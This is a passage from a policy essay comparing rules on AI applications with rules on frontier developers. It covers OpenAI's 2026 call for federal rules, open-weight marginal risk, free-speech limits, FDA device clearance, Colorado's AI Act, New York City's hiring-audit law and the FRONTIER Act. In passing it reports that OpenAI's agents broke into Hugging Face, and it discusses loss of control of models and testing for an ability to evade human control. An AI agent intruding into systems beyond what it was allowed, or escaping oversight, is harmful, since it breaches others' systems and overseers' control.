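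Concern for small firms is therefore a poor reason to prefer rules on applications to rules on a few developers. Rules on automated decisions may still be worth the burden, since they protect far more people in their daily lives. The concern is justified when a law imposes expensive duties at a low threshold. It has little force in California and New York, which reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It has more force in the EU, where the threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute has no revenue condition and more developers will pass it as computing gets cheaper.

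Rules on large developers could still hurt start-ups indirectly. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren pointed out that small companies can use advanced models because bigger companies publish them. If a law made the bigger companies stop, start-ups would lose the models they build on, even if they had nothing to file themselves.

### OpenAI's reversal and the charge of capture

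Regulatory capture means an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. For example, established companies might support a rule because new competitors cannot afford to follow it. The accusation that AI developers are doing this became more pointed on 9 September 2026, when OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules on the most powerful models.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports, with duties that depend on what a model can do. He wanted them to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and not to start-ups or researchers. He also asked Congress not to turn safety rules into a restriction on open-weight models.

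NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal, which is partly true. OpenAI had already supported federal regulation in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. In March 2025, however, it proposed that developers who voluntarily let a federal institute review their models receive legal protection, including relief from state rules on frontier models (Insurance Journal, 2025). Axios (2025) described the leading companies' message that month as a shift from "begging for regulation" to confidence about growth and beating China. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted mandatory federal rules and was backing state laws until Congress acted.

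Lehane's main reason was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which he thought called for more than voluntary commitments. He expected other developers, including those that publish their weights, to approach the capabilities of today's best models, so he thought governments had limited time to prepare. His commercial reason was that people will not adopt AI widely if they don't trust it. OpenAI also had other possible motives. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The campaign in the states had started even earlier. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) described it in July as a backup strategy, after the industry's push for friendly federal legislation had stalled.

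NDTV reported that critics close to the White House accused the companies of seeking rules that would protect their dominance and raise smaller rivals' costs. Stanciuc (2026) was also wary, writing in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind.

The simplest version of the charge does not fit the proposal, because a rule that exempts start-ups cannot raise their costs directly. Lehane wrote that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, so exempting them would leave OpenAI's cheaper competitors alone. The history of SB 1047 doesn't fit the charge either. The bill's thresholds exempted nearly everyone except the leading developers, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial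 California AI bill* (2024). If such rules clearly benefited large companies, more of them would have supported the bill.

Large developers could still capture the rules through their details. Lehane wants duties based on capability but limited to well-resourced laboratories, and these conditions will sometimes conflict. Suppose a company with 30 employees distils a model that can hack into banks. A rule based only on capability would subject the company to the same audits as OpenAI, while the limit to well-resourced laboratories would exempt a dangerous model. OpenAI also wants the leading laboratories to start writing safety standards now, with or without the government. If Congress later adopted those standards, a newcomer might have to copy the internal procedures of companies many times its size. A weak federal law that displaced stronger state laws would also benefit large developers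 most, since they are the ones the state laws cover.

These are reasons to read any bill closely, but OpenAI's support for a duty is not a reason to reject it. The useful test is how much the duty would cost a company trying to catch up, and filing a form that lists names, owners and contacts would cost almost nothing.

### What open models add to existing risks

Published model weights cannot be recalled. Some people conclude that governments should control their release, and others that controlling developers is pointless. The usual way to assess whether governments should control a model's release is to estimate its marginal risk.

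Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this approach in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which Lofgren cited against SB 1047. An analyst first specifies the threat, such as criminals breaking into hospital networks, then estimates how much of it would happen without open models and how well existing defences work. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and finally states the assumptions. The paper found that research at the time was too limited to establish the added risk for many kinds of misuse.

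Suppose criminals break into 100 hospital networks a year with existing tools. A developer then publishes a new model that would raise the number to 130, but hospitals use the same model to find and repair weaknesses, which prevents 20 of the additional break-ins. The model has therefore added 10 break-ins a year. It would be wrong to blame it for all 110, or to ignore the 10 it added because hackers existed before.

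This is a sound way to judge a single release, but it works less well for a series because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases each raise the number of successful attacks by 5%, the total rises by 63%, although no single release looks alarming. The results also go out of date quickly, and an analyst without access to a model before publication can measure its effect only after publication, when nobody can withdraw it.

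SB 1047 contained a version of the same test. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed. Lofgren had also warned that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. The final bill partly answered this complaint, because its shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. Her stronger objection was that developers have a good reason not to publish a model's weights if they may be liable for misuse they cannot supervise.

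Lofgren also relied on a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency. As she summarised it, the agency advised the government not to restrict open-weight models at that time but to monitor them actively for emerging risks. This advice counts against a ban on publishing weights, but it supports a reporting duty, because an agency can monitor these models better if developers must report their test results.

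### Rivals beyond the law's reach

The physicist Steven Koonin (2026) argues more broadly in *Regulating AI Development* that no government alone can control the development of powerful AI, though he accepts that countries can regulate its use within their borders. He starts by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can visit enrichment plants, account for uranium and detect a test from far away. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. He thinks there are no equivalent checks for AI, because the methods are public, the chips are on sale and anyone can copy the weights in seconds.

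He adds that governments keep agreements only when they give up little by doing so, and that AI brings military as well as economic power. Voters will not support restraint for long either, because the same technology improves cancer diagnosis and weather forecasts. A country that slowed its own laboratories would therefore hand the lead to others. Companies might also leave, and Lofgren cited as evidence Meta's 2024 decision not to release an advanced model in Europe because of European rules.

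Koonin's reasoning is persuasive against a plan to stop dangerous models from existing anywhere. His claim that outsiders cannot see a training run is less persuasive at the scale the laws cover. His example is training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented machines, which he considers indistinguishable from running a weather forecast. Training that model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or one-sixteenth of the American threshold of 10^26. A run at the threshold is large enough for the cloud company or power supplier to notice the customer, even if neither could tell what the chips were computing. His point will become stronger as methods improve and smaller runs produce more capable models.

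For now, few companies train frontier models, and officials know who most of them are. The Future Society counted six private companies with models trained using more than 10^24 operations in late 2023. Koonin himself says frontier development is concentrated in a small number of private companies. Those companies also want customers in large markets. A developer that moves its headquarters out of New York still has to register if it offers a frontier model there and has enough revenue. Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and METR (2026) notes that companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. A foreign laboratory that publishes its models' weights and sells nothing abroad is much harder to regulate.

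A report can be useful even when officials cannot control the model it describes. Suppose a developer finds that its model can break a common type of hospital software, a month before it publishes the model's weights. If it tells the government, the government can warn the software's maker, which can prepare a fix before criminals have the model. The warning would also help if a foreign developer that reports to nobody released a model with the same ability six months later.

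Koonin reaches a similar conclusion. He opposes requiring approval before release, but would require frontier laboratories in the United States to document their models' capabilities, test results and incidents, and to show those records in confidence to a designated government body. He would also let that body demand safety measures, which goes further than New York's register. He warns that documentation can turn into "compliance theater", and that officials should not mistake oversight of American companies for control of the technology. Foreign competition is therefore a strong argument against rules that stop or substantially slow domestic development, but it has little bearing on a duty that takes a few hundred hours a year.

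### Code as speech

The constitutional argument applies only to the United States. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which forbid speech before it happens. If publishing a model's weights is speech, courts would probably strike down a law that requires developers to get a licence before publishing them.

The precedents are two cases about encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and putting it on the internet could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him two to one. The judges held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the licensing scheme gave officials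 too much discretion with too little court supervision. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision is influential but not binding.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a means of exchanging information about programming. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later a court in New York upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function and not any idea it expressed.

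Model weights are a harder case than source code. Programmers write source code and can read it, whereas software produces weights by training, and a person who looks at them sees billions of numbers. The judges in Bernstein's case said they did not regard all software as expressive. But researchers publish weights to share their work, and others learn by studying them. No appeals court appears to have decided whether weights are protected speech. A company that keeps its weights secret and sells the model's answers online has a weaker claim to be publishing the weights, although it may have other free-speech arguments about the answers.

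Registration and reporting raise a different question, because the government is making a company speak rather than stopping it from speaking. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertisements, a state can require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts about its services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter when the state demands opinions. In 2024 the appeals court for California ruled against a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. That year it also ruled against a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful material.

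These decisions affect the duties on AI developers unequally:

| Duty | What a court would probably ask | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| A licence to publish weights | Are weights speech, and can an official block them in advance? | Strong, if weights are speech |
| Publishing an assessment of catastrophic risk | Is this a fact about a product, or an opinion the state has demanded? | Moderate and unsettled |
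| Reporting an incident to the state | Is the information factual, and does the state need it? | Weak |
| Registering names, owners and contacts | Does the filing burden or delay speech? | Weak for most companies |

Registration rules are not completely safe from a free speech challenge. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court overturned the punishment of a union leader who had given a speech in Texas without first registering as an organiser. New York requires a large developer to file before it develops or operates a frontier model, and a developer that wanted to publish weights could compare this rule to the one in Texas. But the two differ considerably, because New York regulates a commercial activity by very large companies and its office has no stated power to reject a complete filing. The Court also ruled in 2021 that California could not require all charities to give the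 state their major donors' names, even confidentially, when investigators hardly used them. A state would therefore weaken its defence of a reporting rule if it collected reports and never read them.

SB 53, California's 2025 law, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The developer writes the report itself, and no official has to approve the report or the release, so the law does not require permission to publish a model, though an opponent might describe it that way. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill likewise describes a system for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers and a plan for public computing. A company that publishes weights without the report breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a fine. The free-speech objection to SB 53 therefore has to be that California makes developers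 publish things they would rather not write, which is a weaker and less settled objection than one to requiring permission.

SB 1047 would have come closer to a licence. It too had no approval step, but it would have banned release when the risk was unreasonable and let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban. A court order against publishing is also a prior restraint, so a developer of open-weight models would have had a serious argument against one. The emergency shutdown power that Newsom's agencies recommended in November 2026 could raise the same problem. An order to switch off a dangerous service in a company's own data centre would mostly regulate conduct, but an order not to publish the weights would raise the question the courts left open in Bernstein's case.

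## How application-level rules have worked in practice

Supporters of application-level rules often point to the agencies that already oversee medicines, cars and aircraft. Medicine is a good test of their argument, because American officials have authorised AI products for particular medical uses since 1995. Laws that cover many industries have a shorter and much weaker record. The most ambitious of them, Colorado's AI Act, never took effect, and the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses.

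### Medical devices

Before a company in the United States can sell software that counts as a medical device, it generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The permission covers a stated use, such as finding signs of a stroke on a brain scan, and the size of the model makes no difference. This is a form of licensing, because the agency can refuse. By September 2026 it had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices, 163 more than a year earlier, according to Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them. The devices reached the market by three routes:

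| Route | AI devices | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,553 | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale |
| De Novo | 40 | A new kind of device with low to moderate risk is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | 21 | Clinical evidence supports the safety and effectiveness of a high-risk device |

About 96% of the devices took the 510(k) route, which usually requires no new clinical trial. A company compares its product with an older one, which may itself have been compared with an even older one. Lunde points out that if the first product in the chain had little clinical evidence behind it, the later ones can lack evidence too.

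Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence on every AI medical device on the market by early December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Three had studies of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission. According to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, the search found trials through links in the FDA's own summaries, so it may have missed some. Even if it missed nine out of ten studies of patient outcomes, only about 30 devices, or 2%, would have had such studies.

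This is a serious weakness, although not every device needs such a trial. Engineers can check software that measures the size of a heart by comparing its results with experienced doctors' measurements. A program that recommends treatment does need a trial, because it can be accurate on old scans and still lead doctors to make worse decisions.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices, or 4.8%, had been recalled, typically a little over a year after authorisation. Companies had reported clinical performance studies for only 30% of the recalled devices. For AI devices in general, the share is about half, according to research cited in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. The difference suggests that weak evidence before sale leads to more recalls afterwards, but 43 devices are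 too few to prove it. The low recall rate is hard to interpret, since it could mean that the devices work well or that hospitals do not notice their errors.

General-purpose models fit this system badly. Mesko found no authorised device that used generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices, with an assessment loosely modelled on how medical schools and hospitals examine doctors. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a chatbot is hard to confine to one intended use because it accepts open-ended questions and gives variable answers. Its behaviour can also change when somebody replaces the underlying model or rewrites its instructions. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

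A manufacturer that builds a device on another company's model may not control when the developer changes the model, or learn what changed. Even an expert regulator of applications would therefore benefit from some disclosure by model developers.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado tried to write one law for many industries. Its AI Act of May 2024 covered "high-risk" systems, which help make consequential decisions about things such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care. The duties fell on both developers and deployers, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The Act had no compute threshold, so a small firm that made a hiring tool could count as a developer. Companies had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and the Act required risk management programmes and annual impact assessments.

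"Reasonable care" is hard to define in this field. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. For example, a bank could approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or approve everyone whose estimated risk of default is below 5%, but it usually cannot do both if the groups differ in average risk. Curl and Rozenshtein add that a company that abandons its software may go back to human decision-makers, who have their own biases.

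The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued to block it. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then said he would not enforce it that summer. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The legislature replaced the Act before any court ruled on whether it was lawful.

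Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, the replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law, on 14 May 2026. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Mondaq reports that the new law drops the earlier law's risk programmes and assessments. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describe the main changes.

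| | Act of 2024 | Replacement of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | High-risk AI systems | Automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Risk programmes and annual impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Main requirements that remain | Not applicable | Notices, documentation and rights for consumers |
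| Start | 30 June 2026, after a delay | 1 January 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it |

Ordinary discrimination law still applies. The replacement also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory use of these tools, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A software seller therefore cannot pass that liability to an employer by contract. The law makes allowances for insurers, lenders, health providers, schools and FDA-regulated devices, which reduces the risk that two regulators will ask for the same work. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the law still covers a wide range of businesses.

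The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is a good objection, because a rejected applicant learns from a notice that software took part in the decision but not how it treated everyone else, and detecting bias requires comparing the results for the whole group.

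Because the 2024 Act never took effect, it is unknown whether it would have reduced discrimination. Its history shows that rules on applications can be as hard to keep in law as rules on model developers. Virginia's governor also vetoed a similar bill in 2025, while California's reporting law for frontier developers took effect on schedule. Narrower rules have done better. Illinois enacted a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, and California issued rules on automated employment systems.

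### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act names the uses it treats as high-risk. They fall into eight areas:

- biometric identification and related uses,
- critical infrastructure,
- education,
- employment,
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits,
- law enforcement,
- migration and border control,
- courts and democratic processes.

A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product already covered by EU safety rules, such as a lift. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical records and allow human oversight. Providers must also register most of the systems on the list in the EU's database. Deployers must monitor the system while they use it, among other duties.

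These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for product components. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards companies would follow were late. The amending law, which entered into force in July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review.

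The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 28 months before the first high-risk duties are due to start. This is some evidence against the view that uses are easier to regulate than models, but it isn't conclusive, because the model duties fall on a few companies while the high-risk rules need workable standards for many different products. The EU's bans on certain uses were also simpler to introduce, and most have applied since February 2025.

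The Act gives companies some discretion over whether the duties cover them. A provider may conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. New York City has already given businesses similar discretion, and the results were discouraging.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

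The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 30% of men and 18% of women are selected, the women's ratio is 18 divided by 30, or 0.6. American officials generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. The employer may still be liable under federal or state discrimination law.

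Few employers have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, or about 5% and 3% of the sample. Employers that published neither did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used software covered by the law, and others may have sent their notices by email. Many could have decided that their tools were exempt.

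The law's definition makes it easy for an employer to decide that its tool isn't covered. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Suppose two companies buy the same program. One gives its score 51% of the weight, and the other gives the score and an interview 50% each. Only the first company has to publish an audit, even though the program may reject the same people at both. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition.

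Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation. A published audit with a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more. The employers that publish may therefore be mostly those with good results, which could help explain why nearly all the ratios in *Null Compliance* were above 0.8.

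Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits by November 2024. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although nearly all of those companies use software to manage job applications. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones, so the team spent hundreds of hours finding and preserving the documents.

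Many of the audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. It also selects 12 of another 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 were women, the tool selected 54 of 140 women, and the true ratio is 0.77, which is below the usual threshold. The published audit would still show an acceptable ratio of 0.84.

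The state comptroller then audited the city's enforcement of the law over its first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Its staff found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

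This is strong evidence that the department missed violations. It is weaker evidence about application-level rules in general, because better administration could fix much of what the comptroller found. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, including training staff, routing complaints properly and asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

The law relies on complaints, and better administration would not fix that. A job seeker who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that an employer used an automated tool, and *Null Compliance* notes that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. California's and New York State's rules for frontier developers also let companies judge whether they are covered, but officials can identify and contact most of those companies, which they cannot do for every employer in the city.

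### How many firms each approach reaches

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in 2024 that focusing on use or risk "often results in a far broader regulatory scope" than regulating the technology itself, and gave the EU's AI Act as an example. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went further and warned that governments would end up checking everyone's use of everything, whereas the developer alone could comply with a rule on the technology.

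Rinehart estimates that the proposed rule on automated decisions would cover at least 13,000 businesses and the one on large models at most 15, which supports Hammond on the number of firms. Mowshowitz's warning is exaggerated, because a law can cover hiring and credit without covering what people do with a chatbot at home.

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the proposal to regulate frontier companies, replied in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. He agreed that the EU's approach was too broad, but thought Hammond had confused rules on uses with rules on conduct. A use-based law sets special rules for AI in particular settings, such as classrooms or police departments. Ball preferred conduct-based laws, which forbid acts such as fraud or theft whatever tool the offender uses, and which legislators update if AI makes a new crime possible.

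Ball's example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could guess a person's mood through a phone's camera. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball asked whether ChatGPT had therefore become unlawful in those places, and why software should be barred from inferring what anyone may infer by looking at a face. His question about the scope of the ban is fair, but his comparison with a person is weaker because a manager notices an employee's expression now and then, while software could score every employee's face all day.

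A commenter under the article, evidently Hammond, pointed out that Ball had illustrated his own argument about the EU. He added that even conduct-based law is broader than a compute threshold and does not replace one for deciding which laboratories need oversight. This is a good reply, since a law against fraud applies to everybody and was not meant to help officials identify who is training the largest models. The two men disagreed less than the exchange suggests, because Ball also considered the reporting requirements for frontier models in President Biden's order "basically fine".

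The better answer to Hammond is that a law has to reach many firms if many firms can do the harm. Suppose biased software leads 20,000 employers to wrongly reject ten people each a year, or 200,000 people in total. A rule that costs each employer $25,000 a year would cost $500 million in total. That is $2,500 per wrongful rejection prevented if the rule prevents all of them, and $12,500 if it prevents one in five. A reporting rule for 15 large developers would cost far less but might not prevent any. The number of firms a rule covers is therefore a poor measure of whether it is too heavy without knowing how much harm it prevents. The evidence from New York City suggests that a badly designed rule could prevent very little.

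Maldonado would keep the two kinds of law separate for this reason. Frontier laws address mass casualties and enormous damage, while discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data depend on how people use a system. She wants the laws to refer to each other where that helps, but she doesn't want the frontier category to cover everything that can go wrong with AI.

Legislators can also reduce the cost of wide coverage by working through regulators that businesses already deal with. Diallo (2023), in *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, gives the example of American lenders. In 2023 the federal consumer finance agency applied a decades-old law on equal credit to AI, requiring lenders to ensure their models did not discriminate and to explain in detail why they had refused someone credit. Lenders already had to give reasons for refusals. Diallo accepts that the approach can become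 fragmented when a product falls under several agencies. It also leaves gaps where no agency has the right expertise.

### Whether companies oppose the rules they ask for

Critics sometimes accuse the technology industry of asking for rules on applications only when legislators propose rules on models, and then opposing the application rules too. The charge is plausible for the industry as a whole. Lowenstein Sandler reports significant industry criticism of Colorado's Act, and lobbying helped to shape New York City's definition. But these accounts do not name the companies involved, so they do not show that the same company took both positions, as the charge requires.

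The clearest opponent of an application-level law is xAI, which sued over Colorado's AI Act. But its founder, Musk, had cautiously supported SB 1047, which would have regulated models, so the suit does not show that xAI called for application-level rules and then turned against them. The Justice Department also sued, but it acts for the federal government, which has its own motives for its wider campaign against state AI laws.

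IBM asked for application-level rules in Montgomery's 2023 testimony. xAI's lawsuit is not evidence that IBM was insincere, since xAI is a different company. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but that bill regulated model developers, so their opposition does not count as a reversal on application-level rules either.

Some of the people critics accuse never asked for new rules on uses. Perault wanted only to see existing law enforced, and Ball took much the same position. Ball wrote that LeCun was not calling for rules on uses either, although LeCun had said in 2021 that he generally favoured regulating applications.

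A company can support rules on high-risk uses and still object to a particular bill. For instance, it might reasonably have thought that Colorado's duty of reasonable care was too vague. Its sincerity is easier to judge if it names a rule it would accept that would place a burden on it. Montgomery's proposal partly meets this test, because IBM sells AI to businesses and would have had to assess its own high-risk systems. Perault's proposal does not, because it would place no new burden on developers.

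## The line between development and use in the contest between Washington and the states

Perault's employer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has since accepted a few new duties for developers. It has also proposed dividing power along the line between building models and using them, so that Congress would govern development and the states would police harmful use. On this view, New York should not have passed the RAISE Act, even if every clause in it is sensible, because the Act regulates developers.

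### The roadmap of December 2025

Perault (2025) proposed this division of power in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* in February 2025, before the concessions. He argued that Congress should lead on the design, construction and performance of models, much as Washington, not Texas or California, ran the space race. States would enforce their existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection. But he also wanted regulation to focus on use instead of development, so it was unclear what Congress should do with the power he reserved for it. Under his proposal, no government in the United States would regulate development unless Congress passed a law.

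a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from December 2025, partly answers this. Two of its nine proposals concern the models themselves. A federal technical office would test for national security dangers, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to evade human control. Developers of all but the less powerful foundation models would also have to publish:

- who built the model,
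- when they released it and what period its training data covers,
- its intended uses and the kinds of input and output it handles,
- the languages it supports,
- its terms of service or licence.

This departs slightly from Perault's earlier view that developers need only obey the laws that apply to everyone. The list gives customers a model's intended uses but not the results of the developer's safety tests. The roadmap proposes no register or incident reports, and it does not say that developers would have to let the federal office test unreleased models.

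The roadmap's reasoning about hacking is also weak. a16z argues that AI adds no net risk because it helps defenders as well as attackers, but people can still end up worse off if criminals adopt a new tool within days and a small hospital takes a year. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their best hacking models in spring 2026 so that defenders could get ahead.

The best argument for leaving the regulation of development to Congress is that a company trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If one state requires a precaution during training, customers in the other 49 also get a model built that way, whereas a Colorado rule on hiring changes hiring only in Colorado. This would matter more if the state laws on frontier developers conflicted, but New York rewrote its definitions to match California's, and a company can use much of its paperwork in both states.

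*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example of a real conflict that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave at a panel on 1 December 2026. He pointed to laws that require online services to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do so. Those laws regulate use, and a16z would leave most regulation of use to the states. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the few that regulate frontier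 developers.

### The White House's version

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the civil liberties group EPIC, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. The order instead relies on persuading judges and putting financial pressure on the states.

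The administration has not kept to a16z's line between development and use. The Justice Department sued to block Colorado's AI Act, which regulates uses of AI. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that draws the line more explicitly. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It would also stop states from penalising developers for crimes other people commit with their models. States could still enforce general child-protection laws.

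Whether something is interstate is a poor test for federal control, since companies sell hiring software across state lines too. National security is a better reason for it, at least for models that could help build weapons. The framework also says states should not "unduly burden" lawful uses of AI, so they would lose some of the authority over use that a16z assigns to them.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

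Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, it would have imposed federal duties on developers covering transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

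In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper wrote that the draft could displace the three existing state laws on frontier developers. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze to get courts to strike down state measures. The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases.

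The result was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three tiers, and each tier includes the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a transparency report on each new model, with the results of risk assessments; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
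| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a federally licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether the safeguards are adequate |

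The registration clause nearly copies New York's, with the same details about owners and contacts, but a company would have to renew every year and the fine would be $10,000 a day instead of $1,000. The spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's. Because the bill also requires a company to have revenue, a laboratory that spends billions and sells nothing would still avoid registration and the internal-use summaries.

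In other respects the bill is stronger than the state laws. Losing control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified if a model above the threshold took part. The secretary of commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

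### What section 9 takes from the states

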